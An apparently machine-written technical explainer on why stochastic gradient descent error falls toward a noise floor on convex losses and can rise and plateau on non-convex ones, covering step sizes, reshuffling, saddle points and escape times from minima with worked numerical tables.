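# Why the error of stochastic gradient descent can shrink with more epochs on convex models and grow, then level off, on non-convex ones

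## What does stochastic gradient descent do, and what does "error" mean here?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for training machine-learning models. SGD and its variants train nearly every neural network in use. A model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. SGD changes them in many small steps, each using one training example or a small batch. Training normally runs over the same data many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. SGD descends from a procedure that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 for finding where a function reaches a given value using only noisy measurements of it.

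Some models have a convex loss, meaning that the function that scores their mistakes curves upward like a bowl. On these models, more epochs (passes through the training data) bring the parameters closer to the best ones, up to a limit. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with hills as well as valleys, and on them some errors grow with the number of epochs and then level off. Both results depend on what "error" refers to, and researchers use the word for at least four quantities.

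### Loss, steps and epochs

The smallest possible model is a single number w, which serves as a guess at the next number the data will produce. If that number turns out to be z, let the loss on the example be (w − z)²/2. It is zero for a perfect guess and grows with the square of the miss. Suppose the training data hold two examples, z = 1 and z = −1. The average of the two losses is

F(w) = w²/2 + 1/2,

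which is lowest at w = 0, halfway between the examples. This average over the n training examples is the training loss (statisticians say "empirical risk").

The population loss P(w) is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, which is what matters when the model is used. If the source yields numbers with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then P(w) = (w − 0.5)²/2 + 1/2, and the best guess is 0.5. The two training examples happened to average 0, so the training loss F is lowest at 0 instead. Training lowers F rather than P because computing P requires knowing the source exactly, which nobody does in practice.

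SGD works with the gradient, the slope of the loss. With many parameters the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each. At every step the algorithm computes the gradient g on one example, or the average gradient over a batch of B examples, and moves the parameters a little way against it:

w ← w − ηg.

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. In the guessing model, the gradient on example z is w − z. If w starts at 2 and η = 0.5, the example z = 1 gives a gradient of 1 and moves w to 1.5. The example z = −1 then gives a gradient of 2.5 and moves w to 0.25, which completes one epoch. In the opposite order, the epoch would end at 0.75.

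The gradient of the full training loss here is w, and each single-example gradient differs from it by +1 or −1. This difference is the gradient noise, and its variance σ² is 1 in this example. The noise averages to zero. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses this fact to rewrite SGD as ordinary gradient descent plus a random disturbance with mean zero. The disturbance need not shrink near the solution. At w = 0 the full gradient is zero, but a step with η = 0.5 still moves w to 0.5 or −0.5. Larger batches reduce the noise by averaging, and a batch with both examples removes it.

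One epoch takes n/B steps, so K epochs take T = Kn/B. For example, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, trained an image classifier with 11 million parameters on 50,000 pictures for 40 epochs in batches of 256, which is 196 steps per epoch and 7,840 in total. As is usual, they put every example into exactly one batch per epoch. Theorems often assume a slightly different procedure. In Weissmann's version of the algorithm, each draw is random and independent of the earlier ones, so n/B steps visit each example once only on average.

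### The shape of the loss

The second derivative of a loss measures its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Two functions of one variable serve as test cases throughout. The bowl, w²/2, has slope w and curvature 1 everywhere. It is the training loss of the guessing model without the constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The double well, w⁴/4 − w²/2, has slope w³ − w and curvature 3w² − 1. Its graph is a rounded W, with a hilltop of height 0 at w = 0 and two valley floors of height −1/4 at w = ±1. The curvature is −1 at the hilltop and 2 at each floor.

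A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, F(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tF(u) + (1 − t)F(v) for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1. The bowl is convex, but the double well is not, because the line segment joining its two minima stays at −1/4 while the graph between them rises to 0. A function with a second derivative is convex exactly when its curvature is never negative.

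Strong convexity further requires curvature of at least μ everywhere, for some μ above zero. The bowl satisfies this with μ = 1. The function w⁴/4 is convex, but its curvature 3w² drops to zero at w = 0, so it is not strongly convex. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) proves that adding μw²/2 to any convex function makes it strongly convex with constant μ. Practitioners routinely add such a term as a penalty on large parameters.

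A function is L-smooth if moving a distance d changes its gradient by at most Ld. The bowl has L = 1. On the double well, the curvature grows without limit as w moves outward, so no single L works for the whole line. Between w = −1 and w = 1, though, the curvature stays between −1 and 2, so L = 2 suffices there. Smoothness limits the size of the curvature but not its sign, so a non-convex loss can be smooth.

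With more than one parameter, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its main directions, which are perpendicular to one another. For a function of one variable, the Hessian is just the second derivative. In Garrigos and Gower's restatement of the definitions, every eigenvalue is at least 0 for a convex function, at least μ for a strongly convex one, and between −L and L for an L-smooth one. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue at the current parameters. It is 1 everywhere on the bowl and 2 at the minima of the double well.

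Stacking layers can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues, even in a tiny neural network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss curves up if the two weights move in opposite directions and down if they move in the same direction. A model with one weight w in place of the product would have the convex loss (w − 1)²/2, so the non-convexity comes entirely from stacking the layers.

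### Stationary points

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent without noise would stop there. The bowl has one, at w = 0, and the double well has three. A local minimum has no lower point in its immediate neighbourhood, and a global minimum has no lower point anywhere. Weissmann notes that on a convex function, every local minimum is global and every stationary point is a global minimum.

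Without convexity, a stationary point need not be a minimum. The double well's stationary point at w = 0 is a local maximum, and the origin of the two-weight network is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Full-sized networks have saddle points too, and Kakade warns in the course notes *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more* that starting with all weights at zero often means starting on one.

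A minimum's basin is the region around it from which small steps lead down to it. On the double well, small steps lead to 1 from any positive w and to −1 from any negative w.

### Four quantities that share a name

Optimisation error measures how far training still has to go. It is either the distance from the current parameters to the best ones or the excess of the current training loss over its lowest value. On the bowl, the excess loss is half the squared distance, so the choice hardly matters. For non-convex losses, theorists often use the size of the gradient instead. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) covers deep learning (DL), the training of many-layered networks. Its tables use excess loss for convex results and gradient size for non-convex ones. A small gradient is weaker evidence of success than a small excess loss. At w = 0.01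 on the double well, the gradient is about −0.01, but the excess loss is almost 1/4, nearly the full height of the hill.

The run gap is the distance, after the same number of steps, between the parameters of two training runs that differ only slightly in their starting parameters or their data. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) used this distance, among other measures, to study how tiny disturbances early in the training of neural networks drive otherwise identical runs apart. Two models with a large run gap can still behave the same way. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are about 2.8 apart but make exactly the same predictions.

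Approximation error comes from machine unlearning, the removal of particular people's data from a trained model. The sure way is to retrain without the data, which is expensive, so researchers look for formulas that predict the retrained parameters from the existing ones. The distance between the prediction and the model actually retrained is the approximation error. Qiao and colleagues build their prediction by using Hessians to estimate how the missing example would have changed each later step, and it is for this error that they report a fall with more epochs on convex models and a rise followed by stabilisation on non-convex ones. (Elsewhere "approximation" can refer to how well a class of models could fit the truth at all, which is a separate matter.)

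Test error is the population loss as estimated on examples kept out of training; in classification it is often the share of wrong answers. Population loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap. To see how this relates to optimisation error, write ŵ for the trained parameters and w* for the minimiser of the population loss. Then, as Weissmann sets out,

P(ŵ) − P(w*) = [P(ŵ) − F(ŵ)] + [F(ŵ) − F(w*)] + [F(w*) − P(w*)].

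The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is never larger than the excess training loss, and the third depends on how well the sample represents its source at w*. The fully trained guessing model has zero optimisation error, with ŵ = 0 and w* = 0.5. The brackets come to 0.125, −0.125 and 0.125, so its loss on new data is 0.125 above the best possible.

These errors can move in opposite directions during training. Suppose two runs on the double well start at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, with η = 0.5 and no gradient noise. Each step multiplies w by 1.5 − 0.5w², so the two runs always mirror each other. The last column shows runs from the same starting points on the bowl, where each step halves w.

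| Step | w in the first run | Excess training loss, either run | Run gap, double well | Run gap, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.150 | 0.950 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.845 | 0.020 | 1.690 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.998 | below 0.001 | 1.997 | 0.001 |

On the double well, the optimisation error of both runs nearly disappears over the eight steps, while the gap between the runs grows tenfold and then levels off near 2, the distance between the two minima. Whether the error appears to shrink or grow with training therefore depends on whether it is measured by the loss or by the gap between runs.

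The contrast between convex and non-convex models therefore holds only for particular errors under particular conditions. If the two runs on the non-convex loss had started in the same basin, at 0.1 and 0.2, the gap between them would have widened for a few steps and then closed. On the convex side, Qiao and colleagues' shrinking bound on the approximation error applies to strongly convex losses with step sizes that decay and stay below 2/(μ + L). Convexity alone would not be enough, because with η = 2.5 each step on the bowl multiplies w by −1.5, and the optimisation error and the gap between runs both grow without limit.

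## Why do repeated passes shrink the error on a convex problem, and why does the shrinking stop?

In each step of SGD on a strongly convex loss, the gradient removes a fraction of the distance between the parameters and the minimum, and the gradient noise adds back a roughly fixed amount. Far from the minimum, the gradient removes more than the noise adds, so the error falls epoch after epoch. Close to the minimum, the two balance and the error stops falling, at a level called the noise floor.

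### One step, then many

Let m be the parameters at which the training loss F is lowest. The gradient that SGD uses is ∇F(w) + ξ, where ∇F(w) is the gradient of the full training loss and the noise ξ has mean zero and variance at most σ². Writing E for the expected value and ‖·‖ for length, the expected squared distance to m after one step is

‖w − m − η∇F(w)‖² + η²E‖ξ‖².

No term mixes the noise with the gradient, because the noise averages to zero. Multiplying out the square gives

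‖w − m‖² − 2η∇F(w)·(w − m) + η²‖∇F(w)‖².

The product ∇F(w)·(w − m) measures how directly the gradient points away from the minimum. For a convex L-smooth loss, ‖∇F(w)‖² is at most L times this product. If η is at most 1/L, the last term is therefore at most η∇F(w)·(w − m), which cancels no more than half of the middle term. Strong convexity makes the product at least μ‖w − m‖². Putting these together,

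E‖w_new − m‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖w − m‖² + η²σ².

Now repeat this for T steps from a starting distance D. The starting error shrinks by the factor 1 − ημ every time. So does the noise from earlier steps, which means that old noise fades and only recent noise counts. The leftover noise adds up to at most η²σ²(1 + (1 − ημ) + (1 − ημ)² + …) = ησ²/μ, so

E‖w_T − m‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^T D² + ησ²/μ.

Each epoch is n/B steps, so K epochs multiply the starting error by (1 − ημ)^(Kn/B). A second pass over the data works as well as the first because SGD is minimizing the training loss, and a random training example gives an unbiased estimate of that loss's gradient even if it has been used before. For the population loss, this argument applies only to examples that have not been used before.

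These assumptions are stronger than necessary. *SGD: General Analysis and Improved Rates* (Gower, Loizou and colleagues, 2019) proves nearly the same bound, with a floor of 2ησ²/μ, where σ² is the noise variance at the minimum only, so the noise may be larger elsewhere. The paper also replaces strong convexity with a condition that only compares each point with the minimum, which some non-convex functions satisfy. The error decays geometrically because the gradient always points sufficiently away from the minimum.

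*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) concentrates on strongly convex losses, partly because users of convex models such as logistic regression, a standard classifier, often add the penalty mentioned earlier.

### Five epochs on the bowl

Suppose the guessing model from the previous section has ten training examples, five equal to 1 and five equal to −1. Its training loss is again the bowl, with μ = L = 1 and σ² = 1. If SGD draws one example z at random per step, an epoch has ten steps. With η = 0.1, each step changes w to 0.9w + 0.1z, which multiplies the expected value of w² by 0.81 and then adds 0.01.

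| Epochs | Expected w², start at w = 10 | General bound for that start | Expected w², start at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 34.9 | 0.0462 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 12.2 | 0.0519 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 4.33 | 0.0525 |
| 5 | 0.0553 | 0.615 | 0.0526 |
| 10 | 0.0526 | 0.103 | 0.0526 |

The first epoch removes about 88 per cent of the error. The sixth to tenth epochs together remove almost nothing, because the error is already at its floor of 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.0526. The general bound gives a looser floor of 0.1 because its derivation replaced the bowl's true factor of 0.81 with 1 − ημ = 0.9.

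*Error Lower Bounds of Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2019) bounds the floor from above and below. For small steps on a strongly convex loss, the floor lies roughly between ησ²/(2L) and ησ²/(2μ). On the bowl, both bounds equal 0.05, close to the exact value. The lower bound shows that the floor is a real feature of constant-step SGD, which a better proof could not remove.

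The floor appears in their experiment, where they fitted a linear model with two parameters to 30 data points. They ran SGD 1,000 times from the same start, for 50,000 steps each, with η = 0.01. By step 5,000, about 167 passes over the data, the runs' parameter values formed a cloud around the best fit. The clouds at steps 10,000 and 50,000 lay on top of it. A single run may reach the minimum, but its next step moves it away again.

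### Starting at the minimum

The run in the last column of the table starts at the minimum, w = 0. Its error rises from 0 to 0.0462 in one epoch and then levels off at 0.0526. The loss is strongly convex, so a rise followed by a plateau is not by itself evidence of non-convexity.

Ding and colleagues proved a general version that doesn't require convexity. With a small enough constant step size, each step raises the expected squared distance to the minimum whenever that quantity is below a certain threshold. Once it reaches the threshold, it never drops below it. For the bowl with η = 0.1, their formula gives a threshold of 0.032, somewhat under the true floor because the formula has to hold for a wide class of losses.

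A run can start below the floor, in which case its error grows. Suppose someone trains on the bowl with η = 0.1 until the error settles at 0.0526, then continues with η = 0.2. The floor for the new step size is 0.111, so the error roughly doubles and levels off again. The error also rises to the floor and levels off when a run starts from an exact solution computed by another method.

Two checks help distinguish a noise floor from a rise caused by non-convexity. Its height is roughly proportional to the step size, and it vanishes if every step uses the full training set, because σ² is then zero. The two runs on the double well in the previous section drew apart without any noise, so a noise floor can't explain their gap.

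### Steps that are too large

The bowl also shows why the step size has an upper limit. Each step multiplies w by 1 − η and then adds noise, so the expected w² settles only if (1 − η)² is below 1, which requires η < 2. For a general quadratic loss, the limit is 2/L.

Just under the limit, training still converges to a floor, but a very high one. With η = 1.9 the factor is (−0.9)² = 0.81, exactly as with η = 0.1. The starting error fades at the same speed in both cases, yet the floor is now 19, which is 361 times higher. At η = 2 the expected w² goes up by 4 at every step. At η = 2.1 it grows by a factor of about 6.7 per epoch even without counting the noise. (On neural networks, where the sharpness changes during training, overstepping the limit need not end this way.)

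When SGD picks examples at random, the safe limit on η can be lower than the curvature of the average loss suggests. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses w²/2 and 3w²/2. Their average has curvature 2, so full gradient descent converges for any η below 1. Each SGD step multiplies w by 1 − η or 1 − 3η with equal probability, so the expected w² is multiplied by 1 − 4η + 5η², which is above 1 when η exceeds 0.8. Recent theorems avoid this problem by taking L to be the largest smoothness constant of any single example's loss, here 3, which puts the limit at 2/3.

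### Convex but not strongly convex

Without strong convexity, the distance to the minimum does not shrink by a fixed factor at each step. On w⁴/4, a noise-free step multiplies w by 1 − ηw². With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 at w = 1 and 0.999 at w = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as w approaches the minimum.

The derivation above still works up to its last step. Convexity gives ∇F(w)·(w − m) ≥ F(w) − F(m), so each step satisfies

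E‖w_new − m‖² ≤ ‖w − m‖² − η[F(w) − F(m)] + η²σ².

When we add this up over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel, and the excess training loss, averaged over the steps, is at most D²/(ηT) + ησ². A convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points, so the same bound applies to the averaged iterate, the mean of the parameters that SGD passed through.

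With a constant step, the excess loss again falls towards a floor, now of height ησ². If the length of training is known in advance, the best step is η = D/(σ√T), provided this is at most 1/L. The bound is then 2σD/√T, so training for four times as many epochs halves it. But on a strongly convex loss, training for four times as many epochs raises the factor multiplying the starting error to the fourth power. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that the 1/√T rate is the best possible for convex losses in general.

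Training software normally returns the last parameters, not the average, and good bounds for the last parameters are recent. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, proved a bound whose noise term grows with training. At η = 1/L the term is proportional to √T, so the bound alone would allow the error on a convex problem to rise indefinitely. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, showed that this growth came from the earlier proof and not from SGD. For every constant step below 2/L, they proved that the excess loss of the last iterate is of order 1/(ηT) + ησ², apart from logarithmic factors and factors that blow up as η nears 2/L.

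Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, showed a lower bound for the averaged iterate when each step uses one example. For any constant step size and any number of epochs large enough for training to make progress, there is a convex problem on which the excess loss is at least of order D²/(ηnK) + ησ². This matches the upper bound for step sizes up to 1/L, so improving the guarantee would require further assumptions.

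The lower bound doesn't rule out smaller errors on individual problems, though. Liu's hard problems are bowls with curvature 1/(2ηT), which get shallower as T grows, so T steps are always too few to converge. On the bowl w²/2, whose curvature stays at 1, averaging the iterates eventually brings the error below the floor because the noise in successive steps cancels. Starting from w = 10 with η = 0.1, the squared error after 1,000 epochs is about 0.0002 for the averaged iterate and 0.0526 for the last iterate. After five epochs the average is far worse, at about 4, because it still includes the early steps.

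### Smaller steps, decaying steps and larger batches

The simplest way to lower the floor is to use a smaller step, but this slows convergence. On the bowl, η = 0.01 lowers the floor from 0.0526 to 0.0050, but after five epochs from w = 10 the expected w² is still 36.6, and it takes about 50 epochs to get below 0.01. Gower and colleagues give a rule for reaching a chosen accuracy ε in squared distance. For small ε, the step size should be εμ/(4σ²), and the number of steps grows like σ²/(εμ²) times a logarithm. For ε = 0.01 on the bowl, this gives η = 0.0025 and about 3,960 steps, or 396 epochs, a conservative figure well above what the bowl needs.

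Larger batches instead reduce the noise variance σ². Averaging B independent draws divides it by B, but each epoch then has fewer steps. *Unified analysis of SGD-type methods* (2023) covers a wide family of SGD variants with a single theorem, which leads to the same two remedies, smaller steps or larger batches.

Shrinking the step size during training removes the floor. If the step size at step t is 1/t, the update on the bowl becomes w ← (1 − 1/t)w + z/t, which is the formula for a running average. After T steps, w is the mean of the T examples drawn, wherever it started, and the expected w² is 1/T. That is 0.02 after five epochs and 0.001 after a hundred. Wang and Choromanska list the same 1/T rate for strongly convex losses in general when the step size decays like 1/t.

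The step size must shrink neither too slowly nor too fast. Robbins and Monro's conditions are that the step sizes add up to infinity, so that SGD can cover any distance, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the total noise stays limited. Step sizes can meet both conditions and still make SGD converge slowly. With steps of 1/(10t) on the bowl, about 24 per cent of the starting distance to the minimum remains after a million steps.

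### Reshuffled passes

The bounds so far assume independent random draws. Most training software instead uses random reshuffling, which visits every example once per epoch in a new random order. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so most of the noise cancels over an epoch that uses each example once.

On the bowl with ten examples and η = 0.1, reshuffling lowers the floor at the end of each epoch from 0.0526 to 0.0048. The cancellation is incomplete because each step multiplies the effect of earlier examples by 0.9, so later examples in an epoch count for more. In the middle of an epoch, the cancellation is even less complete, and the expected w² is about 0.021.

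Proving such an advantage in general took a long time. Until 2026, the theory for convex losses covered reshuffling only for steps up to about 1/(nL). With 50,000 examples that means 1/50,000 of the usual limit, whereas practitioners use steps that don't shrink with the size of the data set. Liu closed this gap with a bound for the averaged iterate that holds for every step size below 2/L. Leaving out constants and factors that depend on 2 − ηL, it is

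D²/(ηnK) + min{1, ηnL} · ησ².

For steps below 1/(nL), the floor is ηnL times the floor for independent draws. For larger steps, the two floors are of the same order. Liu also proved a lower bound of the same form, using losses that are twice as steep on one side of the minimum as on the other. With these losses, the random order within an epoch causes a steady drift away from the minimum. The ordinary bowl is symmetric, which helps explain why its floor fell elevenfold at ηnL = 1, where the general formula gives no advantage.

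Reshuffling's advantage in these bounds can take many epochs to appear. If each method uses its best constant step, reshuffling gets the better rate only once the number of epochs exceeds n(LD/σ)². For that to happen within 40 epochs on 50,000 examples, σ would have to be at least 35 times LD. The constants are also loose. An earlier version of the proof, in Liu's *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), has a factor of 51 on the noise term. The result also compares worst cases, so independent draws can still do better on a particular problem. Liu discusses one with four examples, constructed by De Sa in 2020, on which independent draws eventually reach the exact minimum and reshuffling never does.

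*Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the same bound for the last iterate, up to logarithmic factors. It allows step sizes up to 1/(1024L(1 + log(nK))). For 50,000 examples and 40 epochs, this limit is about 1/(15,900L), only three times 1/(nL). The gain is larger for larger data sets because the new limit shrinks only logarithmically with n.

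### Data that one set of parameters fits exactly

The floor also disappears if a single set of parameters minimises the loss on every example at once, a condition called interpolation. Every example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so σ² is zero there and SGD steps no longer move the parameters.

The two losses w²/2 and 3w²/2 from above are such a case, since both are lowest at w = 0. The variance of the gradient noise is w², so the noise shrinks to zero as w approaches 0. With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the expected w² by 0.65. Starting from w = 10, five epochs of ten steps bring the expected w² to about 0.00000004, and it keeps falling at the same rate.

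For merely convex losses, exact fit improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T. Schliserman and Koren prove the faster rate for the last iterate at any constant step size below 2/L, and Liu proves it for the averaged iterate under reshuffling. Geometric decay needs a further condition, such as strong convexity or the weaker condition Liu uses, that the excess loss is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the nearest minimum. Liu periodically restarts SGD from the averaged iterate. Each restart halves the bound on the error, which shrinks toward zero for an exact fit and otherwise toward the floor in the formula above.

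Models rarely fit real data exactly, so the case of a near fit matters. *On the linear convergence of the stochastic gradient method with constant step-size* (Cevher and Vũ, 2017) gives a necessary condition for constant-step SGD to converge geometrically to the minimum. If the condition fails by a small amount, SGD still converges geometrically at first, but only to a region around the minimum whose size is proportional to the step size and to the amount of the violation.

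*When Does Stochastic Gradient Algorithm Work Well?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) measures how nearly a trained model fits its data by the share of examples whose gradients are close to zero. Suppose that at the minimum 99 per cent of the examples have a squared gradient of at most 0.01, and that the others average M. For steps up to 1/(2L) on a strongly convex loss, the floor is then at most (2η/μ)(1 + M) × 0.01, so a few badly fitted examples have a limited effect. In the paper's tests of logistic regression and neural networks on several standard data sets, more than 99 per cent of the examples had a near-zero gradient at the final parameters. On such data the floor can be so low that a convex model's training error still seems to be falling when training ends.

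## What do saddle points, local minima and flat directions do to convergence?

On a convex loss, the gradient always points away from the minimum, so a small enough step against it brings the parameters closer. On a non-convex loss, the gradient may point away from some other minimum, or it may be zero at a saddle point. SGD still lowers the training loss on average until the gradient is small, but the loss may still be high there.

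### What smoothness alone guarantees

If the loss is L-smooth, a step with the stochastic gradient g changes the training loss by at most −η∇F(w)·g + (Lη²/2)‖g‖². On average g equals ∇F(w), and ‖g‖² is at most ‖∇F(w)‖² + σ². For η up to 1/L this gives

E F(w_new) ≤ F(w) − (η/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Now add this up over T steps. The intermediate losses cancel, and the last loss cannot be below the minimum F_min, so the expected squared gradient, averaged over the steps, is at most

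2(F(w₀) − F_min)/(ηT) + ηLσ².

Like the convex bounds, this bound has a term that shrinks with more epochs and a floor proportional to the step size. If the length of training is known in advance, the constant step size that minimizes the bound is √(2(F(w₀) − F_min)/(LTσ²)), provided this is at most 1/L. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, a rate that Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan established for an iterate picked at random from the run.

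Because the proof doesn't use convexity, it only bounds the size of the gradient. The gradient is small near any stationary point, including a saddle point or a poor local minimum, so we can't tell from the bound which stationary point the run approaches or how high the loss is there.

### A slow start on the double well

Suppose gradient descent starts on the double well at w = 0.001, just beside the hilltop, with η = 0.1 and no noise. Each step multiplies w by 1.1 − 0.1w².

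| Step | w | Excess training loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.2500 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.2500 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 0.045 | 0.2490 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.2432 | 0.115 |
| 60 | 0.293 | 0.2090 | 0.268 |
| 70 | 0.633 | 0.0898 | 0.379 |
| 80 | 0.919 | 0.0060 | 0.143 |
| 90 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

The loss barely changes for 40 steps, then about 95 per cent of its total fall happens between steps 50 and 80. The gradient is smaller at step 20 than at step 80, although the excess loss is about 40 times higher at step 20.

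Near a stationary point where the curvature in some direction is −c, each step multiplies the distance in that direction by 1 + ηc. Starting from a small distance d, the run therefore needs about

ln(1/d)/(ηc)

steps to get a distance of order 1 away. Here that is 6.9/0.1 = 69 steps, and the run was at w = 0.59 by then. The starting distance matters little, since a start a thousand times closer to the hilltop only doubles the time. The curvature matters much more, and a hilltop with curvature −0.01 would hold the run for about 6,900 steps.

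A run can also move towards a saddle point and slow down there before moving away. Suppose the two-weight network from the first section, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, starts at (0.5, −0.499) with η = 0.1. The difference between the weights shrinks at each step while their sum, initially 0.001, grows. The loss falls from 0.78 to 0.503 in the first 20 steps, as the run approaches the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 0.5. It is still 0.496 at step 50, but below 0.003 by step 90. Someone who stopped this run at step 40 would see an error that had fallen and levelled off, much as it does at a noise floor.

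### When noise helps a run leave a saddle point

Gradient noise moves a run off the hilltop even if it starts exactly there. If each gradient has independent noise with standard deviation 0.01, the effect of the early noise grows along with w, and the run behaves like a noise-free one that started about 0.002 from the hilltop, on a random side. It leaves within about 60 steps.

A strict saddle is a stationary point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, a definition that includes local maxima. In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) proved that, under their assumptions, SGD has zero probability of converging to a set of strict saddles, wherever it starts. The set may be a whole ridge of connected saddle points, a case that earlier probability-1 theorems did not cover.

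The assumptions matter as much as the conclusion:

- The loss is smooth, its gradient norm never exceeds some G, and neither low losses nor near-zero gradients occur infinitely far out.
- The noise is bounded and averages to zero. At every point it also pushes in every direction by at least some fixed amount on average.
- The step size shrinks during training in proportion to 1/t^p, with p above 0 and at most 1.
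- On a connected set of saddle points, the negative eigenvalues stay a fixed distance below zero, and any positive ones stay a fixed distance above it.

A "probability zero" result also sets no deadline. The run can spend a long time near a saddle before it leaves.

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives examples outside these assumptions. In one, the loss on each example is xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum and full gradient descent moves away from it at any step size. With η = 1, an SGD step multiplies w by 0 or by 3. The first time x = 1 is drawn, w becomes 0 and stays there. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 has avoided this, but w in that run has grown by a factor of 59,049, so the expected value of w is about 58 times its starting value. Averaging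 w over runs would therefore suggest that SGD escapes the maximum, when nearly every run is stuck there.

SGD can approach the maximum even when neither factor is zero. With η = 0.8, the factors are 0.2 and 2.6, and their product is 0.52, so a typical run shrinks towards the maximum. When η is below 0.5, the product exceeds 1 and SGD escapes. The product's absolute value also exceeds 1 when η is above about 1.28, but steps that large would drive SGD away from a minimum too.

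Ziyin and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with η = 0.8, and most ended up near the maximum. They then added w⁴/4 to the loss, which gave it two minima, near ±0.71, with a maximum between them. The runs gathered at the maximum again, and none converged to either minimum, although many had started close to one.

The avoidance theorem doesn't cover these cases because the step size is constant and the noise is proportional to w. The noise violates the theorem's conditions both close to the maximum, where there is almost none to push the run away, and far from it, where it is strong enough to push the run back.

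The same thing happened in a network with one hidden neuron. It computes w₂(w₁x)², and its only input, x = 1, has the label −1 half the time and 2 the other half. The lowest possible loss is 2.25. With η = 0.001 the runs reached it, but with η = 0.1 all 1,000 runs ended at (0, 0), where the loss is 2.5. Every second derivative is zero there, so the point isn't a strict saddle, and the avoidance theorem would not apply even if the noise met its conditions. These examples are deliberately tiny, and Ziyin and colleagues left open whether large networks ever converge to saddle points in this way.

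### How noise moves a run between minima

SGD has more trouble escaping a local minimum than a saddle point, because the gradient steers it back toward the minimum from every direction. Escaping a minimum requires a long series of noisy steps that happen to point uphill.

A short calculation shows how unlikely this is. Suppose a run climbs out of a basin at the speed at which it would normally roll down. At each step the noise must cancel the gradient and then supply the same amount again, so it has to equal −2∇F(w). With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction, this has a relative likelihood of exp(−2‖∇F(w)‖²/σ²). The step raises the loss by about η‖∇F(w)‖². Multiplying the likelihoods over a climb of height H gives exp(−2H/(ησ²)), and the expected waiting time is roughly the inverse,

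exp(2H/(ησ²)).

For the double well, H is 1/4. With σ = 1, the estimated waiting time is exp(5), or about 150 steps, for η = 0.1. It is about 22,000 steps for η = 0.05 and 490 million for η = 0.025. At 196 steps per epoch, as in the image classifier of Qiao and colleagues, the last two are about 112 and 2.5 million epochs. Halving the step size squares the estimate. The formula omits factors that matter less as η shrinks, so only the estimate's growth is reliable.

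Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, turned this kind of estimate into a theorem about the time to reach the global minimum. They used large-deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. For a small constant step size η, the expected time is approximately exp(E/η), with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent. E combines the difficulty of moving between all the stationary points on the way.

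Their worked example is a function of two variables with three basins separated by two saddle points. The run starts in the middle basin, with the global minimum at one end and a far basin, deeper than the middle one, at the other. A run that goes straight to the global minimum only has to leave the middle basin, but some runs first fall into the far basin and take so long to leave that they dominate the average time. The depth of the far basin therefore determines E, even though a run can reach the global minimum without entering it.

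The experiment matched this prediction. For each of several step sizes, the researchers made 500 runs and counted the steps each took to come within 0.01 of the global minimum. The logarithm of the average step count grew linearly in 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted almost as well as the best-fitting line (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The step counts also fell into two clusters, roughly one for the direct route and one for the detour.

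If every local minimum is global, E is zero and the time is no longer exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some networks have this property, such as those with a hidden layer that has at least as many units as there are training examples.

The theorem assumes noise in every direction at every point, but this assumption fails for a network that fits all its training examples exactly. Even where the noise persists, the time estimates imply that a run can stay in one basin for any realistic length of training, and its error can appear to have settled permanently.

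### Most directions are nearly flat

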